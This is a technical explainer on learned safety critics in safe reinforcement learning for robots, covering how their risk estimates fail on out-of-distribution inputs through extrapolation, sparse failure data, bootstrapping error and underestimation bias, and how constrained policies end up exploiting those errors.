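# Out-of-distribution inputs to learned safety critics

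## What a safety critic is and what it assumes about its training data

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action in a given situation is to lead to failure later. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a robot or program learns a task by trial and error, to keep the learner from taking actions that would damage the robot or its surroundings. The critic learns from records of earlier behaviour, including failures. Its estimates can be trusted only where those records have coverage, meaning that they contain the kind of situation and action being evaluated.

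In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic on the experience of a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk at 0.3 metres per second in a setting where falls did no harm. They then set the robot the task of moving at 0.4 metres per second, with the critic ruling out movements likely to end in a fall. A faster gait can put the legs into positions and speeds that the slow walk rarely or never produced. The critic is a neural network, so it returns a number for these too, but there is no way to tell from the number whether it is based on hundreds of recorded steps or none. Inputs like these, for which the training data has little or no coverage, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

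### From a limit on failures to an estimate of risk

A state describes the situation at one moment: for the robot, its joint angles, speeds and posture. An action is the command that goes to the motors. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The safe version adds a limit:

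$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[I(s_t)\big]<\epsilon$$

Here $I(s)$ equals 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated risk. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and a policy that maximises reward under such a limit is a constrained policy. Other versions replace the yes-or-no failure with a running cost and cap its expected total. *ProSh* (2025), a method for blocking risky actions, does this.

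The failure signal is cheap to define, since anyone can see that a robot has fallen over. But it arrives too late to be of use: $I$ stays at 0 until the robot is on the floor. The critic's task is to carry the signal backwards to the actions that made the fall likely. Srinivasan and colleagues do this with a Bellman equation, which defines the score of one step through the score of the next:

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

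Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's next action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the signal with every step. Their default was $\gamma=0.7$.

Suppose the robot's front foot has begun to slip, and a long stride from that position leads to a fall half the time and a complete recovery otherwise. A fallen state scores 1, so with $\gamma=0.7$ the long stride scores $0.7\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times0)=0.35$. If an action one step earlier always causes the slip, and the policy always takes the long stride next, that action scores $0.7\times0.35=0.245$. With a limit of 0.1, the paper's default, the critic rejects both actions. The scores for the three steps before that are 0.17, 0.12 and 0.084, so an action that leads to an even chance of falling five steps ahead scores below the limit. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points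 out that the score is a plain probability only when $\gamma=1$ and every episode ends at the first failure.

For a real robot, these numbers come from a network trained on recorded transitions (state, action, next state, failed or not). Training moves the network's output towards the right-hand side of the equation, which includes an estimate for the next step from a slightly older copy of the same network. This is called bootstrapping. The 0.245 is right only if the 0.35 is, and the 0.35 is an extrapolation if the data contains no long stride from a slipping foot.

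The training data must include risky behaviour so that the critic can learn from failures. But the critic's score for an action also depends on what the policy does afterwards. If the data come largely from an early policy that makes many mistakes, a cautious action looks dangerous because mistakes followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on new runs of the policy, with the critic already restricting its actions. In these runs they chose actions with scores just below the limit, where the boundary between safe and unsafe most needs testing. However, they computed the training targets using the unrestricted policy's next actions, because the critic rejected almost every action early in training.

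### Three ways to use the score

The most direct way to use a safety critic is as a mask, which sets the probability of every action scoring above $\epsilon$ to zero and keeps the policy's relative probabilities for the rest. Continuous motor commands can't be listed and masked one by one, so Srinivasan and colleagues sampled a batch of candidates from the policy, discarded those scoring above $\epsilon$, and sampled from the rest, favouring those the policy made more likely. If no candidate passed, the robot took the one with the lowest score. Such actions typically steadied the robot and halted its progress on the task for the rest of the episode.

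A critic can also shape what the policy learns. The training objective then gains a term $\nu\,(\epsilon-Q(s,a))$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ sets the weight on risk. With $\nu=5$, a limit of $\epsilon=0.1$ and an estimated risk of $Q(s,a)=0.3$, the term reduces the objective by the equivalent of one unit of reward. Training raises $\nu$ while the estimated risk exceeds the limit and lowers it while the risk is below the limit. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) lists later refinements that reduce the multiplier's oscillation. The penalty does not block any action when the policy acts, and *ProSh* criticizes Lagrangian methods for offering no formal guarantee, either during training or for the finished policy. Srinivasan and colleagues used the mask and the penalty together in a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning).

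Recovery RL uses separate policies for the task and for safety. The task policy ignores safety. When the critic scores its proposed action above the limit, a second policy, trained only to lower the critic's score, acts in its place. This is a safety filter, and the second policy is its fallback policy. Training works because the system records the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, so that the task policy learns what its bad proposals lead to. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. The drawback is that the same critic both triggers the fallback policy and trains it. If the critic wrongly scores a dangerous region as safe (a false-safe error), the fallback policy may steer into that region.

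This design is still in use. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a critic with the same Bellman equation to guard a real robot arm while it learns to insert a USB plug. They warn that such a critic's estimates may degrade where earlier data is sparse, and they do not claim to guarantee zero violations.

### Margins instead of risks

A different tradition, from control theory, asks whether failure is still avoidable at all. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and its product is a safety value function. Let $\ell(s)$ be the present distance to failure, negative once failure has happened, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the defining equation as

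$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it is steered as well as possible. A car two metres from a wall has $\ell=2$, but if it needs three metres to stop, $V$ is already negative and the car will crash. The filter allows the task policy's action if the next state has $V\ge0$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Wang and colleagues computed $V$ on a grid for a model car on a race track, and the set of safe positions shrank inwards from the edges of the track as the car's speed rose. They also note that this switching can make the motion jerky when the task policy keeps driving towards the boundary of the safe set.

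A higher score from a safety critic means more danger, while a higher score from a safety value function means a larger safety margin. Papers do not use these names consistently. *CrossSafe* (2026) applies the term "HJ safety critic" to a margin, and *FAITH* (2026) has an "optimal safety critic" for which zero or below means safe. The usual critic also predicts how one particular policy will perform, while the value function assumes the best possible control. If a clumsy policy would fall from a state but an expert one would recover, that state has high risk according to the clumsy policy's critic and a positive margin according to the value function.

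Grids work for a car with five state variables but not for camera images, for which the usual tool is a latent world model. A learned encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a learned transition model predicts how the code changes with each action. A critic or value function can then learn from predicted futures, with no further real failures. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a latent world model to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Their filter can guard only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the world model's data needs good coverage too. In unfamiliar scenes the model may wrongly predict a safe outcome, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes. The encoder can also give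 a safe and an unsafe state the same code, and the filter then has to treat them alike, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026).

Nakamura and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on the same world model. A simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Without a filter, it toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials. An SQRL-style critic with a risk limit of 0.1 reduced this to 28% and left 4% of trials unfinished. Tightening the limit to 0.05 gave 22% toppled and 70% unfinished. The margin-based filter toppled a block in 20% of trials and finished the task in the remaining 80%. The difference between 20% and 22% is one trial, so the margin-based filter was hardly safer than the stricter critic, but it interfered with the task far less.

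### The coverage assumption

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a policy masked by their critic keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$ throughout training on a new task. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for their experiments:

1. *Exact estimates.* The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action it has experienced.
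2. *No small risks.* Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with probability greater than $\epsilon$.
3. *Coverage.* The pre-training data contains the states and actions that will come up during training on the new task.
4. *An escape.* Every safe state offers some action that can lead to another safe state.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the masked policy fails with probability above $\epsilon$. Then at some point it takes an action that can lead directly to failure, and because there are no small risks, the chance of that failure exceeds $\epsilon$. The action's true score is therefore above the limit, so the mask should have removed it and the policy could not have taken it.

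Coverage enters at the words "should have removed it". The mask reads the critic's output and has no access to the true score. The exactness assumption makes the two equal, but only for experienced pairs of state and action, and it is the coverage assumption that turns every pair the new task can produce into an experienced one. Drop it, and the robot may reach a pair whose true risk is 0.6 while the critic's output is 0.03. The mask lets the action through, the contradiction never arises, and the theorem has nothing to say about what follows. (In the appendix, where coverage comes fourth in the list, the assumption is stricter still: the pre-trained policy must also give every action some probability.)

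This is a strong assumption, because training on a new task is meant to produce behaviour that the old task did not. The better the training works, the further the policy is likely to move from the old data.

The proof has two other weaknesses. The first is the discount. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.7$, an action that causes a fall 12% of the time satisfies the no-small-risks assumption, yet it can score as low as $0.7\times0.12=0.084$ and pass the mask. Requiring a somewhat larger minimum risk seems to fix this. The second, which matters more here, is that the exactness assumption defines the true score by the dynamics of the *pre-training* environment, so even perfect coverage of states and actions does not help if the same action now has a different result. Later guarantees also rely on the critic. Those in *ProSh* hold during training and depend only on how accurate the learned cost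 critic is.

### What the 2020 experiments found

The experiments used three simulated environments, each with an easier task for pre-training and a harder one afterwards. In the "drunk spider" world, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. A walking robot went from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second or, in a variant, kept its speed while the friction under its feet rose by 25%. A five-fingered robot hand first learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an extra eighth of a turn without dropping it.

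SQRL's agent fell into the lava in only 1% of cases while it learned. The walking robot fell around 5% of the time, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least of all the methods tested, including four earlier approaches to safe learning, but the version without a critic ended up better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to false-unsafe errors, in which an overly cautious critic rejects actions that would have been safe. Raising the limit $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 led the spider to risk the bridge instead of taking the detour.

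These results were good for their time, and they show that a critic can still work after a modest change of task. The changes tested were a third more speed, a quarter more friction and half again as much rotation, and the failure rates don't show how quickly performance would worsen under larger ones. Srinivasan and colleagues list the handling of "out-of-distribution queries to the safety-critic" among the topics for later work "motivated by our analysis". A recent system for in-hand manipulation, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), pairs a learned value function with a fallback policy, and so scores margin where SQRL scored risk.

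### Four ways for an input to be new

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

The policy may reach a *new state*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) defines as a state that is not in the dataset and treats separately from a new action. The distinction matters because every score is suspect in an unfamiliar state, including the score of the fallback policy's action. Robots tend to reach such states gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) observes that failures usually develop over several steps, as disturbances carry the policy into unfamiliar states.

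The policy may instead propose a *new action in a known state*. For example, a robot that always slowed down before a turn may try to take it at full speed. This case is milder because a filter can fall back on familiar actions. Nakamura and colleagues tested a version of it with a simulated car whose world model had only seen driving straight and turning left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, so the missing action made it too cautious. But critics often make the opposite error and rate dangerous unfamiliar actions as safe, which is why conservative critics are designed to rate unfamiliar actions as dangerous.

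In both cases the policy has changed but the world has not, so *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) does not call them distributional shifts. It reserves that term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data. Two of those mechanisms matter most to a safety critic.

*Changed dynamics* means that the same action in the same state now has different consequences, so $p(s'\mid s,a)$ has changed, for example because a battery has weakened or a joint has worn out. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) points out that the failure states stay the same in such cases, but the behaviour that leads to them may be very different, and the robot often cannot observe the change directly. This is perhaps the hardest of the four to detect. The critic's answer can be out of date even when its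 input is entirely familiar, so checking whether the input resembles the training data would not reveal the problem.

*Changed observations* means that the same underlying state now looks different, so $p(o\mid s)$ has changed, for example because of a new camera, different lighting or a dirty lens. Nakamura and colleagues tested something close to this. Their robot arm was trained on one red bag of Skittles over a wooden table, and they then gave it bags in other colours and covered the table with a black cloth. The filter still prevented every spill. (Wibowo and colleagues might well call a new bag a changed scene rather than a changed observation, but the two look much alike to a filter that uses camera images.) The same filter failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which were stiffer and had contents of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the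 image encoder, pre-trained on many images, represented all the bags similarly, while the transition model had too little training data to predict how a stiffer bag would move. The test can't show whether they are right, because the M&M's bags differed in both looks and dynamics, and each trial replayed a single recorded movement.

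## Why the critic's estimates fail on unfamiliar inputs

Training corrects a safety critic's estimates only for the states and actions in its training data. Its estimates for other inputs depend on how the network happened to fit that data. This alone would make some unfamiliar inputs look safer than they are and others more dangerous. But some features of the usual training methods bias the estimates towards "safe", and one of them also spreads errors from unfamiliar inputs to familiar ones.

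### Extrapolation: an average guess or a continued trend

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs moved away from the training data, neural networks' outputs often drifted towards a single constant. This constant was usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Previously, the common belief was that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

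Researchers trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested each network on shifted data, such as sketches instead of photographs. To measure the shift, they trained a small second model to tell the test data from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant value, and this held for three loss functions (the formulas that measure a network's error in training).

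They propose that this happens because of the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds to its signal. On unfamiliar images the signal shrank as it passed through the later layers, so the output came mostly from the biases, which alone gave nearly the constant. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports the same shrinkage in a network trained on photographs of objects and animals and tested on house numbers. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that one type of classifier for tables of data gives the same prediction for all sufficiently distant inputs.

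On unfamiliar inputs, a network's output tends to drift towards a constant, and whether that constant is a cautious answer depends on the training labels. Kang and colleagues scored a network 1 point for classifying an image correctly, −4 for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points on average. As the images became less familiar, a network that predicted the points for each option therefore drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training labels never included "abstain", almost never abstained.

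A safety critic can underestimate risk on unfamiliar inputs when most of its training data is safe. Far from that data, its estimate should drift towards the best constant prediction, which under squared error is the average label. Suppose a critic learns from records labelled 1 if a failure followed and 0 if not, and 2% of them are failures. Its estimate should then drift towards about 0.02. If the filter's limit is 0.1, it would accept almost any input sufficiently unlike the training data. A safety value function has the same problem if most recorded states are comfortably safe, because the average margin is then positive.

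This is a deduction, because Kang and colleagues tested no safety critics and leave Q-learning, the family of methods to which these critics belong, to later work. The constant also depends on how the critic is built. Bootstrapped targets raise the average, because a failure also raises the scores of the steps before it. With $\gamma=0.7$, one failure adds at most $1+0.7+0.49+\dots\approx3.3$ to the sum of the targets, so the average stays below about 0.067, which is still under the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, one failure can add up to 100, and the average may be far above the limit. Class balancing matters even more. If half of every training batch consists of failures, the constant becomes 0.5 and the critic rates strange inputs as dangerous. Ju and colleagues draw a fixed share of each batch from stored failures for other reasons, but this should have some of the same effect.

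On unfamiliar inputs, a critic's estimates may drift towards a constant that depends on what happened in the most unusual situations in its training data, rather than on the average over all the data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes copies of the language model Llama 2 7B that were trained identically except for the answers given to unfamiliar questions. On new unfamiliar questions, each copy drifted towards the answers it had learned for the unfamiliar training questions. If critics behave similarly, a dataset with a 2% failure rate overall, but mostly crashes in its most unusual situations, would produce a more cautious critic than the overall rate suggests.

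There is also good evidence that a network's outputs do not always move toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues themselves found that when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimated age moved further from the constant, toward higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Images altered to fool a network also moved its outputs away from the constant. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports unpredictable behaviour on inputs that could never have appeared in the training data.

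In small networks, the output often continues the trend at the edge of the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The output of the most common type, the ReLU network, is made of straight pieces, so beyond 3 it follows a line, roughly $6x-9$. At $x=6$ that gives 27 where the true value is 36, and the gap keeps growing. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the output of an infinitely wide network can grow without limit, and that a single layer normalisation (a step that rescales the signals within a layer) keeps it bounded, though it can still be wrong.

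A critic that extends a trend to unfamiliar inputs can underestimate or overestimate the risk. For example, the walking robot might fall in 4% of its runs at 0.2 metres per second and in 2% at 0.3, because very slow steps make it wobble. A straight line through these points gives a risk of zero at 0.4, where the faster gait starts to become dangerous. If falls had become more common between 0.2 and 0.3, a straight line would have overestimated the risk.

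Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. Networks tend towards a constant output when they use normalisation, confine outputs to a fixed range or take inputs with very many dimensions, while the outputs of networks with few inputs and an unrestricted output range diverge. Kang and colleagues also saw the signals shrink in networks without normalisation, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Still, the division seems a reasonable guide. A critic that reads camera images is more likely to fall back on an average, while one that reads a few joint angles is more likely to continue a trend. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number than an absurd one.

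### Too few failures on record

Even close to its data, a critic can accurately place the boundary between safe and dangerous only where it has examples of both. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose the records contain 1,000 successful stops that began at least 15 metres from an obstacle, and two crashes in which braking began at 3 metres. A critic that puts the boundary at 5 metres fits all of these records, and so does one that puts it at 14. The first would accept positions between 5 and 10 metres, where the car cannot stop in time, and the second would reject safe positions between 10 and 14. Another thousand stops from 15 metres or more would not narrow the range of boundaries that fit the records.

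The usual measures of quality hide this. A critic that outputs zero for everything is correct on 1,000 of the 1,002 records. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026), a paper on predicting unsafe states of drones and similar machines, warns that a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss the critical cases. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, observe that existing methods tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous events. We would expect both errors if the data don't determine where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

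An unsafe action can also look safe by chance. If an action fails one time in five and the data contain three attempts, the probability that all three went well is $0.8^3\approx0.51$, so the data are slightly more likely than not to show no failures. A robot with continuous movements will rarely try *exactly* the same action in the same state even three times. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to this combination of rare dangerous events and a very large number of possible situations.

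Coverage of failures can also shrink during training, because the policy fails less often as it improves and newer data contain hardly any failures. Ju and colleagues warn that the critic may then fit the current stage of training and forget kinds of failure it had learned to recognise, so they store old failures separately. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives this worry some theoretical support from image classification. It shows that, in an idealised late stage of training, data from an old task behave like out-of-distribution data once a network no longer trains on them. Old failures may likewise become unfamiliar to the critic again.

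### How bootstrapping carries errors backwards

Bootstrapping spreads the critic's errors from inputs with little data to recorded actions. The training target for each recorded action depends on the critic's estimate for the action the current policy would take next, and the data may not contain that next action.

Suppose a car is 30 metres from an obstacle and the driver coasts. This brings it to 12 metres, where the driver brakes hard and stops in time. The dataset contains many such drives. The policy in training also coasts at 30 metres, but at 12 metres it prefers to brake gently, which no driver in the data ever did and which always ends in a crash. With $\gamma=0.7$ and a score of 1 for the crash, the true scores are:

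$$Q(12\text{ m},\text{gentle})=0.7\times1=0.7,\qquad Q(30\text{ m},\text{coast})=0.7\times0.7=0.49$$

The critic was never trained on gentle braking at 12 metres. Suppose it outputs 0.02, the average estimate from before. The target for coasting at 30 metres is then $0.7\times0.02=0.014$, and training moves the critic's estimate towards it. With a limit of 0.1, coasting passes, although its true score under this policy is 0.49. Both the state and the action are familiar when coasting at 30 metres, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss this error, just as it misses changed dynamics.

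The error also spreads to earlier actions. If the policy always reaches 30 metres by the same route, the four actions before that point also have true scores above 0.1, and all of them pass.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this bootstrapping error. They express it as a bound on $\zeta_k(s,a)$, the distance between the estimate and the true value after $k$ rounds of training:

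$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the error in fitting this round's target. In the braking example, the fit at 30 metres is perfect, so $\delta_k=0$, and the error at 12 metres is $0.7-0.02=0.68$. The bound on the error at 30 metres is therefore $0.7\times0.68=0.476$, which equals the gap between 0.49 and 0.014. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only for recorded actions, so $\delta_k$ can stay large indefinitely for gentle braking.

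Kumar and colleagues studied rewards, where the harmful error is an overestimate. They trained a simulated running robot only on recordings of an expert. The resulting policy earned negative rewards while the critic predicted very large positive ones, and adding more recordings did not fix it. The braking example shows why, since a thousand more drives in which the driver coasts and then brakes hard would produce a thousand more targets of 0.014. Kumar and colleagues also mapped the errors in each cell of a small grid world and saw large errors spread from rarely visited cells into well-covered ones.

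Safety critics have the same problem. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) points out that a learner with a fixed dataset can't collect new data to correct these errors. A learner that still acts in the world will eventually brake gently at 12 metres, record the crash and correct its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) warns more generally that value estimates may be arbitrarily poor when the data lacks the corresponding transitions. Training in a learned world model doesn't remove the problem, because the model can wrongly predict that gentle braking works.

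### Picking the safest-looking action

The failure in the braking example depended on one risk estimate that happened to be too low. Some critics are trained on a target that tends to select such underestimates, because it uses the lowest estimated risk among all possible next actions.

Suppose a state has ten available actions, each with a true risk of 0.5, and the critic's estimates are correct on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of the ten will nearly always be too low, averaging 0.35, about 1.54 standard deviations below the true risk. The average minimum would be 0.44 with two actions and 0.25 with a hundred. Larger errors increase the underestimate. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be for actions with little data, the lowest of ten averages 0.19.

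Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. One step earlier, the true risk is $0.7\times0.5=0.35$, but the target is $0.7\times0.35\approx0.24$. If there are ten equivalent actions here too, with fresh errors of the same size, the lowest estimate averages about 0.09. Within two steps a state with a true score of 0.35 has slipped below a limit of 0.1. (Real errors are rarely independent, so this is close to a worst case.)

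For rewards, where the learner picks the *highest* estimate, this bias is well known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that gaps in the data can cause it even when every sample is exact. They gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a curve to samples for each action, leaving out two neighbouring states that varied by action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the samples but were further from the true values in the gaps, which increased the bias.

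Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared critics' estimates of future cost in two established methods with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found severe underestimation in a method that reuses old data. They expect the bias to be worse there because the estimates are less accurate to begin with. These measurements are better evidence of the bias than of its cause, because a critic that lags behind an increasingly unsafe policy would also give low estimates.

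Many methods train two critics and use the lower estimate, which is a cautious choice for rewards. Using the lower estimate for costs is reckless, so Xu and colleagues leave this technique out of their cost critic.

### Averaging over actions or assuming the safest one

The size of this bias depends on which next action is used to compute the critic's target. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues averages over the actions the policy might take, and *Safety Modulation* (2025) does much the same. In the example with ten actions, the average of the estimates is 0.5, with a typical error of only 0.03. But averaging only partly prevents the bias. Once training penalizes the policy for estimated risk, it shifts the policy towards actions with low estimates, some of which are low by mistake. Gao and colleagues describe the bias in this indirect form, as do Wu and colleagues.

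Averaging can also make safe states look dangerous, because the estimates include a clumsy policy's mistakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. They instead train the critic to estimate how dangerous an action is if the fallback policy takes over at the next step. If the estimates are exact, this critic allows every policy that the averaging critic would allow, and usually more.

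When some actions are missing from the data, assuming the safest action is the less reliable choice. Zhang and colleagues note that errors from unrecorded actions build up over successive steps, so they exclude these actions from the critic's targets. Safety value functions have this weakness by definition because they take the highest margin over all actions. *V-OCBF* (2025) points out that when a filter is learned from a fixed dataset, the action with the highest value may never occur in the data, in which case no recorded transition supports the target.

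Assuming the safest action can also narrow the data, because if the fallback policy generates the training runs, they contain little except cautious behaviour. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm whose safety policy may never grasp a bag, so the critic's training data include hardly any of the grasps and pulls it will later have to evaluate. They added actions from the task policy to the training data, used a smoother margin and made the interventions gentler. Together, these changes raised the rate of safely completed tasks on a real arm from 38% to 80%, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the better coverage.

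### Which errors get corrected

False-safe and false-unsafe errors may be equally common at first, but their rates then diverge. Suppose a critic scores one action at 0.05 when its true risk is 0.5, and another at 0.5 when its true risk is 0.05. A filter with a limit of 0.1 lets the dangerous action through (a false-safe error) and blocks the safer one (a false-unsafe error).

If the robot is still learning from its own experience, it will try the dangerous action and on average fail by the second attempt. The failure enters the data and the score rises. The robot never tries the harmless action, so nothing corrects that action's score of 0.5 unless the network happens to generalise from something similar. In the same way, a beginner who avoids narrow roads never finds out that they are manageable. Learning by experience thus removes false-safe errors, but only through real failures, and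 it tends to leave false-unsafe errors in place. Milder risks take longer to detect. An action that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of ten clean attempts in a row, each of which seems to confirm that the action is safe.

With a fixed dataset, or a critic that no longer learns, this correction is missing and only the selection of low estimates remains. A policy trained to minimize the estimates tends to choose the dangerous action, so that action's score of 0.05 spreads into the targets for earlier steps. The policy avoids the harmless action, so the score of 0.5 mostly doesn't spread. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) relies on the same asymmetry for rewards, where it prefers underestimates because the policy update does not spread them. Gao and colleagues apply the argument to costs, where overestimates spread less. The argument is weaker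 for critics that average over an unrestricted policy, since the average includes the harmless action's inflated score if the policy still proposes that action.

A critic trained on a robot's own failures should err mostly on the side of caution in places the robot has often visited. In places the robot has never been, the critic may still rate unsafe states as safe, because no failure has yet exposed those errors. A new task may take the robot to those places.

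## What a wrong estimate does to a constrained policy

A safety critic that makes few mistakes in testing can make many in use. A test usually measures how often the critic is wrong about a fixed collection of actions, whereas training pushes a policy toward the highest-reward actions that the critic accepts. If dangerous actions have high rewards, the ones that the critic wrongly accepts are among the highest-reward actions left.

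### Why rare errors come up so often

Suppose a robot chooses among 100 candidate actions, 40 safe and 60 unsafe. The unsafe ones are variants of a shortcut, and each pays more than any safe action. The critic accepts all the safe actions and wrongly accepts 2% of the unsafe ones, with independent errors. The probability that at least one unsafe action passes is

$$1-0.98^{60}\approx0.70$$

A robot that picked at random among the actions the critic accepts would choose an unsafe one about 3% of the time, but a robot that picks the accepted action with the highest reward chooses an unsafe one in 70% of its decisions. Lowering that rate to 1% would require a critic that wrongly accepts only about one in 6,000 unsafe actions.

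Real errors are not independent, because a network tends to give similar actions similar scores. If the 60 unsafe actions formed six groups of ten that passed or failed together, the chance that at least one would pass would be 11%. If all 60 passed or failed together, it would be 2%. Even a 2% chance per decision gives a 64% chance of at least one unsafe action in 50 decisions, if errors are independent between decisions. A 2% error rate per unsafe action may also be too low for a shortcut that the training data never contained. If the critic wrongly accepted 10% of the unsafe actions, again independently, at least one would pass in 99.8% of decisions.

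The example also assumes that unsafe actions bring higher rewards. If reward were unrelated to safety, the robot would choose an unsafe action about 3% of the time, as in the random case. If unsafe actions brought the lowest rewards, it would never choose one while a safe action was available. The harm caused by a critic's errors therefore depends on the task's rewards as well as on the error rate.

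Training a policy with continuous actions amounts to a similar search, even though the policy doesn't list 100 candidates, because each update shifts it towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. According to Gao and colleagues, the result is that high-reward actions that break the limit look safe, and the policy selects them. This adds to the bias towards low estimates inside the critic's own training.

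### Why the best policy has no margin

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit. A task is tempting if at least one such policy exists.

They prove that in a tempting task the expected cost of the optimal policy exactly equals the limit. A small example shows why. Suppose the limit is 25, and someone proposes a policy with a cost of 15 and a reward of 100 as the best one. A tempting policy has a cost of 65 and a reward of 200. Before each episode, toss a biased coin and follow the tempting policy 20% of the time. The expected cost is now $0.8\times15+0.2\times65=25$, which is still allowed, and the expected reward is $0.8\times100+0.2\times200=120$. The proposed policy was therefore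 not the best, and the same argument rules out any policy that leaves part of the limit unused. (The proof needs policies that carry an extra yes-or-no indicator, which can play the part of the coin.)

In training, however, the policy must rely on the critic's estimate of the cost. If the estimate is 10% too low, a policy with an estimated cost of 25 has a true cost of about 27.8 and breaks the limit. If the estimate is 10% too high, the true cost is about 22.7 and the policy only loses some reward. So a critic equally likely to be slightly too high or too low would lead to a violation about half the time.

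*Don't Trade Off Safety* points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an underestimated cost can make the policy unsafe. For example, subtracting 10 from every estimate preserves the ranking, so it changes no decision based on reward, but it moves actions with an estimated cost between 25 and 35 under the cost limit of 25.

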